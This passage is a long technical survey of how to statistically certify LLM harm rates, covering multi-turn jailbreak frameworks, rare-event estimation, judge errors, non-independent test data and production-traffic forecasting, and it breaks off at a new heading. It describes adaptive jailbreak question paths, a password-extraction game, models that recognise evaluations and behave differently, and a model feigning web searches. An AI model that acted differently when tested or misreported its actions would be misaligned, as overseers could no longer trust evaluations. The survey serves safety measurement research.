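*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) presents C3LLM, a framework for bounding the risk that a model gives dangerous help at some point in a conversation. The researchers took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Of these, 28 concern chemical and biological harm and 40 concern cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions that approach it indirectly, for instance through the life of a historical figure, and the researchers kept 100. A conversation consists of five different questions from that list, so there are about nine billion possible sequences per goal.

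A Markov process picks the questions, which here means that each choice depends only on the current question, the ones already used and, in one version, whether the model refused. There are four versions:

- random questions, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak prefix (text meant to stop the model from refusing);
- a path through a graph that links questions with similar meanings;
- the same kind of path, but ending at a question close to the harmful goal;
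- an adaptive path that tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

For each goal and version, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations with each of six models from 2024 and 2025. They used GPT-4o to judge whether any reply revealed the goal, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which is binomial tail inversion at both ends with a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Each conversation starts afresh, so the 50 are independent draws.

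The table gives the median lower and upper limits on the harm rate for the adaptive version.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
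| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

The highest median lower limit in the main results was 72.1%, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with random questions and jailbreaks. This corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50, so 50 draws are enough to show that a model is dangerous under a given attack.

They are far too few to show that a model is safe. Nova Premier's 7.1% is the upper limit for a perfect result, with no harmful conversation among the 50:

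1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%

A company that needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which lowers the limit to 5.8%. A model that passed all 50 conversations could still fail in 58,000 of every million drawn in the same way. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% would take 299 conversations without a failure. Wang and colleagues report that their intervals stabilize at around 50 samples, but when no failures occur, the two-sided upper limit keeps falling, to 3.6% at 100 conversations and 0.37% at 1,000.

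Each model also has 272 intervals, one for every combination of goal and version. For all 272 upper limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the limit for a clean set of 50 would have to rise to 15.8%. The medians in the table summarize typical results and have no 95% guarantee.

The choice of distribution had a large effect on the results. On cybercrime, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 with random questions and jailbreaks was 2.8% to 20.5%, which corresponds to four to five harmful conversations in 50. With the same model, goals and judge, the adaptive rule for choosing questions produced 16 in 50. Neither rule reproduces the mix of questions that a company's customers ask, so neither interval bounds the harm rate in ordinary use.

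The framework finds risks that fixed tests miss. Wang and colleagues sent each of the 100 questions on its own and recorded how often it produced a harmful answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit was more than five percentage points above that rate in 157 of 160 cases.

Four of the six researchers had earlier presented certificates for counterfactual bias at ICLR 2025. A model shows this bias when its answers change because a prompt mentions a different demographic group. In that work, one draw is a random prefix, which the tester attaches to every prompt in a fixed set before comparing the answers. The certificate covers new prefixes from the same distribution but not new questions, because the set of questions never varies. C3LLM varies the questions and their order, but only within a list written for one harmful goal.

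### One prompt at a time

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem further by fixing the prompt, so the only randomness left is in which tokens (words and word fragments) the model generates.

They first apply Clopper-Pearson intervals to sampled answers. Each experiment is limited to about 1,000 generated tokens, so it yields few answers. For prompts that produced no harmful answer, the upper limits run from 3.8% (about 95 answers) to 28.4% (about 11 answers). The lower limit in these cases is zero, so the interval can't distinguish a model that never gives a harmful answer from one that does so once in a million tries.

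Nazeri and colleagues find a positive lower limit on the harm rate by searching the tree of possible answers. Each step along a branch adds a token, and multiplying the token probabilities along the branch gives the probability that the model will produce that text. They assume that once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too, so the search can stop at the first harmful point on a branch and count the whole probability of reaching it. The total over the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true harm rate, since any branches the search has missed could only add to the total.

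The tree is far too large to explore in full, so Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a "harmful direction". They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the model's internal activations for each group, and take the difference as the direction. They then expand the partial answers that are both probable and close to that direction. If the direction is badly chosen, the search finds less harm and the limit is lower, but the limit is still valid. The limit has no β because it is a sum of computed probabilities and doesn't depend on random sampling.

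The search showed that, at one temperature setting, Llama 3.2 3B has at least a 1 in 1.7 million chance of giving an answer that counts as harmful when asked for bomb ingredients. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.) Sampling gave an upper limit of 4.9%, about 80,000 times higher, and the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

The tree search helps only when harm is rare. At the highest temperature, 10% of Llama 3.1 8B's sampled answers about hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi counted as harmful. Sampling gave a lower limit of 2.7%, while the tree search gave one of less than one in a trillion, because the harm was spread over a huge number of different answers and the search reached very few of them.

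The judge in most of these experiments is a list of forbidden words. Under one list, any answer to the Wi-Fi question that names Scapy counts as harmful, although Scapy is a Python package with many legitimate uses in networking. A word list satisfies the assumption about continuations, since a forbidden word stays in the answer whatever follows. A more careful judge might not, because it could reasonably label "Mix the descaler with bleach" as harmful but label the full sentence harmless when it continues "and you will make a toxic gas, so keep them apart". With such a judge, the search would count harmless answers and the lower limit could be too high.

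### From prompts to users

Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. A company can't fill this gap by repeating the calculation for many prompts and adding up the results. Suppose it certifies a harm rate of at most εᵢ for prompt i, which makes up a share wᵢ of its traffic. All it can conclude is that

V ≤ Σ wᵢεᵢ + (share of traffic that uses other prompts).

If 300 certified prompts cover 40% of the traffic and each has a limit of 1%, the bound is 0.4% + 60% = 60.4%. The uncovered share, here 60%, is usually large because users phrase requests in so many ways. The company also has to know how much of its traffic each prompt accounts for, which depends on its users.

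This approach gives a weak guarantee and needs many samples. For all 300 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the company needs 866 clean answers to each prompt, or 259,800 in total. Only 299 clean conversations drawn at random from real use would certify a 1% limit for all traffic. One answer per prompt is enough in that case because each draw samples both the prompt and the answer.

Repeated answers can instead be used to bound how many prompts would be dangerous if users tried them repeatedly. Such a bound has two levels. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives one for agents that perform many tasks. It first bounds the agent's performance on each sampled task from a finite number of runs, then uses the scenario approach to extend the result to new tasks.

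For the chatbot, a prompt would be a task and an answer would be a run. If the company drew 368 prompts at random from its traffic and collected 955 clean answers to each, it could state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of prompts have a harm rate above 1%. This takes about 351,000 answers and implies only that the overall harm rate is at most about 2%, but it also limits how many prompts can be far more dangerous than average.

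### Harm rates below 1/N

If N draws produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation probability at 95% confidence is about 3/N, so a smaller upper limit requires an extra assumption about the model or its users.

Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p of producing the bad behavior (its elicitation probability) to a score ψ = −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries above them, and extend that line beyond their test results.

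Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and along the line it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would very probably have found nothing.

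The forecast target is the single most dangerous query, which is different from V. Jones and colleagues also use the fitted tail to estimate the aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of the experiments measured p as the probability of one specific harmful sentence or of a keyword within it. This probability can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling and judging thousands of answers, but it can miss answers that give the same dangerous information in other words. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases.

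Like a certificate, the method requires the test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. It also requires the line to stay straight well beyond the data, and the ten highest test scores to represent the kinds of query that will be most dangerous in deployment.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied what happens when these assumptions fail. They split the forecast error into three main parts. The first comes from random variation among the top scores, which affects every model and, with ten scores, tends to make the forecast too high. The second comes from a curved tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the test contains no example of a rare, dangerous kind of query, which tends to make the forecast too low.

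A game built to produce the last problem puts a password in the model's instructions. The model must never reveal the password, and each user prompt tries to extract it. About 0.32% of the prompts end in text that an optimization algorithm tuned against the model. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one.

In a harsher version, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest of five families and the deployment prompts from the other four. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 combinations of random seed and password. The root-mean-square error was 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.8 when both sets came from the same mix. These results show how inaccurate forecasts can become when the same-distribution assumption fails. Because Schwarzer and Niekum broke that assumption on purpose,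 the 67 out of 70 is little evidence of how often forecasts would be too low for ordinary traffic.

Their results on real prompts are better evidence for that. They used 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median shortfall ranged from 5-fold to 246-fold, with no clear trend by model size. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than the 100 to 1,000 in the original study, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm. Even so, a company that treated such a forecast as an upper limit could underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

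Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail is easier to forecast. In the original password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, lighter fine-tuning that changed the model very little reduced it by a factor of 3.2. Fine-tuning produces a new model, so any certificate computed for the old one no longer applies.

### Building a rare event from common ones

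Subset simulation can also estimate small probabilities. Engineers have long used it to estimate how often structures fail. For a probability of one in 100,000, they find the threshold that the most dangerous 10% of samples exceed, generate new samples above it, and find the top 10% of those. Over five such steps, the 10% fractions multiply to one in 100,000. With 20,000 samples per step, the method needs about 100,000 samples, while direct sampling needs about ten million for a relative error of 10%.

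*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how close a sample is to failure with a score computed from embeddings, instead of requiring a formula from the engineer. (Wang and Dong's group is separate from the one behind C3LLM.) For jailbreaks, *SCARCE* takes the embeddings from Llama Guard 3, a model that judges whether text is safe, and counts a reply as a jailbreak when that model gives it a more than 80% probability of being unsafe. The method therefore assumes that harmful and harmless replies occupy different regions of Llama Guard 3's embedding space.

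Wang, Dong and colleagues also assume that a fraction η of users are attackers and that everyone else causes almost no harm, so the overall jailbreak rate is η times the rate among attackers. Automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. If η is one in 1,000, the overall rate is therefore between 0.005% and 0.025%. The SCARCE estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, because the researchers computed them by multiplying η by success rates from a finite set of attacks.

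The result of this calculation is small mostly because η is small, and nobody measured η. A success rate of 15% is easy to bound without a rare-event method. If 150 of 1,000 independent attacks succeed, binomial tail inversion gives an upper limit of about 17%, and multiplying by η gives 0.017%. If attackers are ten times as common as the company thinks, this figure is ten times too low.

The assumption about ordinary users matters even more. Suppose the company tests 3,000 conversations with ordinary users and finds no harm. Without assuming these users are harmless, it can only conclude that their harm rate is at most 0.1%, which is about six times the limit on the attackers' contribution. Ordinary users, whose harm rate the calculation had set to zero, would then account for most of the bound on the total.

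SCARCE's theorem gives only a lower bound on the true probability, whereas a safety claim requires an upper bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability, provided that the estimate at each step is not too high on average. An estimate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence therefore means that the true rate is at least one in 200,000.

Other recent methods also produce estimates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers whose internal representations suggest that harm is likely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and, like SCARCE, multiplies conditional probabilities over a series of levels. It also proposes a way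 to score such estimates that accounts for the different consequences of overestimating and underestimating.

### What judge errors do to a certified rate

All these figures depend on the judge. A certificate based on an automated judge bounds the share of conversations that the judge flags, which may differ from the share that are harmful. Let recall be the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags, and let the false-alarm rate be the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

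flagged rate = V × recall + (1 − V) × false-alarm rate.

The last term can't be negative, so V is at most the flagged rate divided by the recall.

Suppose the chatbot company tests 1,000 conversations and its judge flags none. With a perfect judge, the harm rate would be at most 0.30% at 95% confidence. To check the judge, experts find 100 harmful conversations, and the judge flags 80 of them. (These and the other error rates below are assumptions made for the example.) The company now has two quantities to bound, so it gives each half of the 5%:

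- the recall is at least 70.8%;
- the flagged rate is at most 0.37%;
- V is therefore at most 0.37% / 0.708 = 0.52%.

The judge's missed cases have raised the certified rate by about three quarters.

False alarms can inflate the limits more when harm is rare. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1% and the judge also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In 1,000 conversations, it will flag about 11, about ten of them harmless. If the company treats all 11 as possible harm, the upper limit on the flagged rate is 1.96% and the limit on V is about 2.8%, or 28 times the true rate.

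The remedy that takes the least work is for experts to read the 11 flagged conversations. If they confirm only one as harmful, the company can bound the rate of confirmed cases at 0.56% and divide by the judge's recall, which lowers the limit on V to 0.79%. The correction for missed cases is still needed because the experts haven't read the 989 conversations that the judge passed.

SCARCE uses the same relationship to correct its estimates:

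V = flagged rate × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. Here it gives 1.1% × (1/11) / 0.8, or about 0.13%, as a best estimate with no allowance for sampling error. Precision and recall both depend on the kind of conversation. When Wang, Dong and colleagues applied the correction factor from one kind of jailbreak to another, the estimate was off by about 42%. After they measured the factor again on the new attacks, the error was 2.9%.

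The 100 conversations used to measure recall must therefore resemble the harmful conversations that real users have. If they all come from a public set of blatantly harmful requests, the judge may catch 80% of those and still miss every wrong refund deadline. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for recall, because when 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a judge that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

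*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) provides certificates for the judges themselves. Each certificate holds for a particular model, system prompt, method of choosing tokens and distribution of prompts. If any of these changes, the company has to recompute the certificate on labelled examples from the new distribution. An update to the chatbot can therefore invalidate the judge's certificate, even if the judge stays the same.

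Some C3LLM results depend more than others on the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4o, for which Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues give no error rate. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations, the lower limit of 72.1% for DeepSeek-R1 would fall only to about 71%. If it caught only 80% of harmful conversations, the upper limit for a set of 50 with none flagged would rise from 7.1% to 8.9%. Results with a single flagged conversation in 50, such as Claude Sonnet 4's median result on chemical and biological harm, are the most open to doubt, because at a 5% false-alarm rate a model that never gave harmful help would have two or three of its 50 conversations flagged on average.

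## Are test conversations independent draws from real use?

The chatbot company can take its test prompts from a fixed benchmark, a program that generates them, or logs of real conversations. For the same N and number of violations, the formulas give the same bound in all three cases, but the bound applies to a different distribution in each.

Nobody draws benchmark prompts at random. If the company runs all 520 AdvBench prompts, only the model's wording varies between runs, so a clean result bounds the average harm rate over those 520 prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a benchmark's questions as draws from an unseen "super-population." That helps compare two models' skill, but the company can't check whether its customers' questions come from the same population.

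A generator produces independent prompts if the company restarts it for each one. Asking a language model for a list of 500 prompts doesn't work as well, because each prompt is influenced by the earlier ones. Even with independent prompts, ε is a share of the generator's output rather than of real use, and that output depends on the generator's instructions.

Logs come closest to the real use a client wants to know about, but a certificate based on them applies only to the people who used the service during the logged period, excluding whatever the company filtered out.

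### Public chat logs

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, if they agreed to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations between 210,000 users and 25 models. These took place on a demonstration page and on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models.

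WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both record real use, but they differ a lot. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

WildChat also differs from ordinary chatbot traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger version of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that this version over-represents heavy users and contains many prompts that seem to come from programs filling in templates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one template that appears in 81,196 WildChat conversations.

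### Tests built from production traffic

AI developers have better logs, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its own. The researchers picked user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated judges then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers ran the same judges on live traffic to see how accurate the forecasts had been.

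The traffic came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. In the simulations, an older model had written all the earlier replies in each conversation.

One of the tests amounts to a certificate. Before examining GPT-5.4's live traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that it would contain no new kind of misbehavior at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They sampled about 700,000 items and assumed that their audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A behavior with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%. This calculation is binomial tail inversion with k = 9 and β = 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which brings the total error probability to 5%. The audit found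 nothing new, but the result depends on its assumed sensitivity. The only evidence for that sensitivity is that the audit would have caught one fairly common behavior in an earlier model.

### A hundred users with a hundred conversations each

Suppose the company recruits 100 users at random, each user has 100 conversations with the chatbot, and the company sets its limit at the highest of the 10,000 harm scores. If the conversations were independent, the one-score formula would give a bound of 0.03% at 95% confidence. But if one user always asks about recipes and another always asks about weapons, a user's second conversation adds little information beyond the first. In the extreme case, where the score depends only on the user, N is 100 and the bound is 3%.

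The 3% bound holds no matter how strongly a user's conversations depend on one another, provided the users are independent draws. In the proof of the one-score formula, the bound fails only if every score lies below q, the score that a fresh conversation exceeds with probability ε. The probability that all 100 of one user's scores lie below q is at most the probability that any given score does, which is 1 − ε. Because the 100 users are independent, the bound fails with probability at most (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰.

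| Sample of 10,000 conversations | Bound if all are independent | Bound for any dependence within users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users, 100 each | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 users, 10 each | 0.03% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 users, 1 each | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The smaller figure can fail if some users are much more likely than others to trigger violations. If the chatbot exceeds a fixed limit in every conversation with 2% of users and never with anyone else, V is 2%. There is a 13% chance that none of these users are among the 100 recruits. The company would then see 10,000 conversations within the limit and certify a rate about 1/67 of the true one.

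Real users repeat themselves. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual habits barely changed over six months and that differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes within one person's use. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found a WildChat user who requested versions of the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations.

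### Clustered errors in published evaluations

Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions are based on the same text. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group. A group counts as one observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, while uncorrelated scores leave the standard error unchanged.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent questions, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones.

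This correction is designed for averages and doesn't help when a safety test finds no violations, because every score is then zero and so is the clustered standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against intervals based on the normal distribution for fewer than a few hundred data points, and the company has only 100 users.

It can instead count the users who had at least one violation. If there are three, binomial tail inversion gives an upper limit of 7.6% on the share of users who would have at least one violation in 100 conversations. V can't be higher than that share, so 7.6% is also a valid but cautious upper limit on V.

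### Prompts, conversations or users

The company must decide what counts as one draw, such as a message or a whole conversation, because the choice changes the rate it certifies. Williams and colleagues sampled single messages, which gives long conversations more weight. A limit of 1% per reply allows up to 10% of ten-reply conversations to contain a violation. Control engineers face the same choice. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022) points out that successive states of one run are correlated and follow different distributions, and that guarantees for single steps become uninformative as the number of steps grows.

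Treating the whole conversation as one draw avoids this, but heavy users can still dominate the sample. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of English WildChat conversations involved fiction. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

The percentage of users affected and the percentage of conversations affected are both correct measures, but a certificate for one doesn't cover the other. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users have 80% of its conversations, divided evenly among them. A certificate that at most 1% of users are affected would still allow half of these heavy users to be affected, and they have 40% of all conversations.

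If the client cares about the share of conversations, the company should draw conversations at random from its whole log, so that heavy users appear in proportion to their use. Random selection makes the draws independent even when the log is full of near-copies. The certificate then holds for that log but doesn't automatically extend to new users. The company can learn little about the next user from a log with only 100 users, however many conversations it reads.

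Counting users requires knowing which conversations came from the same person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has limited metadata. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, but one person may use several addresses and several people may share one. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with the 677,000 conversations from those addresses. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers before their analysis, which protects privacy but makes it hard to group messages by user afterwards. A company can avoid this problem by selecting its sample before it deletes the identifiers.

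### The price of dependent data

Scenario theory offers little help when test conversations aren't independent. If all 3,000 are copies of a single random conversation, that conversation's score becomes the limit, and V exceeds 1% with probability 99%. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, argues that some scenario sample sizes remain valid unchanged when the scenarios depend on one another, but this example shows that can't be true in general.

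Some conformal prediction methods handle grouped data, such as conversations grouped by user. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the simplest, which is to draw one observation from each group and apply the ordinary procedure. The hierarchical method of *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) uses all the observations, but requires the groups to be exchangeable, as well as the observations within each group. With either method, a guarantee for new users still depends mainly on the number of users.

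A guarantee for one user, based only on that user's history, needs even more data from each person. According to *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), the number of observations must exceed 1/α − 1, where α is the permitted error rate. At 1%, that means at least 100 conversations from the same user. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims to reduce this number by combining a group's first few observations with data from other groups.

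Other results cover dependence over time, such as the burst of similar complaints that follows an outage. They assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time, and "mixing", meaning that distant observations are nearly independent. The usual technique is to cut the record into blocks and use every other block, leaving gaps between them. In the bounds on averages in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014), N observations in blocks of length t count as only N/(2t) independent observations, and any dependence that remains across the gaps reduces the confidence. According to *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023), this approach multiplies the required sample size by roughly the time it takes for observations to become nearly independent.

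If complaints on the chatbot resemble one another for about a day, a 30-day month provides 15 nearly independent days. Whether the company tests 1,000 conversations or a million, the one-score bound at 95% confidence is then about 18%, before any allowance for the remaining dependence.

Conformal methods can do better on some series. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that the usual coverage holds approximately for stationary mixing data, with a fairly small loss of coverage in experiments. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) bounds this loss by a "switch coefficient", which measures how much the joint distribution changes when certain stretches of the series are swapped. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) gives an example in which the coefficient equals one, its maximum. In that case, at a target error of 1%,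 the bound guarantees nothing for any sample larger than 100. The company would also need a trustworthy value for the coefficient, which user traffic doesn't provide.

### Testing until the envelope passes

Independence can also break down after the company has drawn its sample. Suppose an envelope's V is just over 1%. It has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no violations in 299 fresh conversations. If the company draws another 299 conversations after every failure, the envelope has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, and it will pass eventually if the company keeps testing. Refitting the envelope after each failure doesn't remove the problem, because each new envelope can also pass by luck.

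As with several envelopes, the remedy is to divide β by the number of planned attempts. With ten attempts and a total β of 5%, each test has a β of 0.5% and needs 528 clean conversations. Abandoned attempts count too. If the company can't say how many attempts it will make, it can assign half of β to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. The first test then needs 368 clean conversations, and each later test needs about 69 more than the one before.

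After a failed test, the company can add the old test conversations to the data used for fitting, but it needs new ones for the next test, even if it changes the chatbot instead of the envelope. Suppose V = 2% and a test of 299 conversations contains about six violations. If engineers write rules to block those six prompts and rerun the same conversations, they will find no violations, although V has hardly changed.

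Williams and colleagues reported their repeated analyses unusually openly. They registered forecasts in March 2026, replaced them in April after improving their method but before looking at the outcomes, and corrected data errors after seeing the results. They tested whether their forecasts beat those based on deliberately difficult prompts, and the p-value (the probability of a result at least this favorable if there were no real advantage) was 0.135, then 0.006, then 0.047. If they had planned three analyses and divided a 5% significance threshold equally among them, only the second would have passed. They say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

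### When the model or its tools change

A certificate is about outputs, so its distribution P depends on the model as well as the users. In WildChat, the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update on 27 June. An update that increased toxic replies could have made an earlier certificate false, even if users kept asking the same things.

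System prompts (a company's standing instructions to the model) and tools matter too. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. System prompt updates may explain part of the variation within a deployment.

Their largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the test setup and the live one. With a perfect copy of the live setup, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A company that tests its chatbot without the live refund tool could make a similar mistake.

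The certificate should therefore name the model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and lapse when any of them changes. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not learn of every update. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes recording the model's responses and measuring how far later ones differ from those of the previous period and from the original baseline. The baseline comparison can reveal a slow drift that may look negligible from one month to the next. A large difference is a reason to retest, but a small one isn't enough to renew the certificate, since the change may affect prompts the company isn't tracking.

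### When the model recognizes a test

Even an unchanged model can behave differently in tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each one as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations. The tests were often recognizable from exam-style questions and requests for a specially named solution file.

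A model that can recognize a test may not act on that recognition, so a separate monitor looked for signs in the model's written reasoning that the model thought it was being evaluated. These signs appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of live traffic. The rates may also rise during training. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports an increase from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model from the same training run.

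OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarizes an experiment in which researchers suppressed this awareness in a model and its rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The suppression may have had other effects on the model, so these figures are only a rough guide to behavior in real use.

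When a model recognizes a test, the prompts behind the certificate no longer produce the same distribution of outputs as in live use. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognized 99% of tests, only about three of 299 clean conversations would be evidence about live behavior, and three clean draws limit V only to 63%. The company would need about 30,000 such tests to get 299 informative ones.

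More realistic tests are a better solution. When Williams and colleagues regenerated replies in real conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also compares evaluations with live traffic by how often a model mentions being tested, but cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

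### A sampling procedure that meets the assumptions

The company can avoid most of these problems by sampling live conversations:

1. Fix the model version, system prompt, tools, envelope, judge, ε, β and number of attempts.
2. Choose a period, such as four full weeks, and treat each whole conversation as one draw.
3. Let users and the model proceed as normal, with no sign that anyone might select the conversation.
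4. At the end of the period, use random numbers to pick 299 conversations from the complete log.
5. Score all 299, and count any that the judge can't score as violations.

If none of the sampled conversations is a violation, then at most 1% of that period's conversations are violations, at 95% confidence. This holds however similar the conversations are and however unevenly people use the chatbot, because the company chooses the sample at random. With a million conversations spread evenly over 100,000 users, about two-thirds of such samples would include no user more than once.

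*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends random audits for a related reason. Companies that release changes based on offline tests alone stop observing how those changes perform in real use, so the link between test scores and real outcomes can weaken unnoticed. Running live experiments on a random fraction of the approved changes lets companies keep checking that link.

The company can't sample conversations from users who refuse to let it read them, and these users may ask about different things from everyone else. It must therefore add these conversations' whole share of traffic to the limit, as it does for traffic that uses uncertified prompts, unless it assumes that the two groups of users are alike.

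The results also arrive late. Williams and colleagues measured live behavior from 7 to 21 days after release. On that schedule, a chatbot with a million conversations a month would have had about 700,000 before its company could start scoring the completed sample. The certificate would cover that period, and to apply it to the next period, the company would have to argue that traffic hadn't changed.

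Before launch, a company has no live conversations to sample. If it has an earlier chatbot, it can replay those logs through the new model, as OpenAI does, but the certificate then covers single replies in conversations that the old model shaped. A company without logs can try public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the misbehavior rates with those in private traffic. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the private rate. Errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest in the six categories most closely tied to using tools and carrying out tasks, so WildChat would be a poor guide for a chatbot that issues refunds.

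The company can also launch gradually, opening the new chatbot to a random 1% of its customers and sampling their conversations before admitting everyone else. These conversations are real draws from the intended users, but the first customers have to use the chatbot before anyone can certify it.

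## When user traffic changes after testing

After the company certifies its chatbot, customers may start asking about different things, which can raise V. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a change in traffic affects a related certificate, which covers the precision of a selective classifier. Such a classifier answers only when it is confident enough, and its precision is the share of those answers that are correct. Precision differs from containment, but both certificates assume that certification and deployment traffic come from the same distribution.

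### A certified classifier on new traffic

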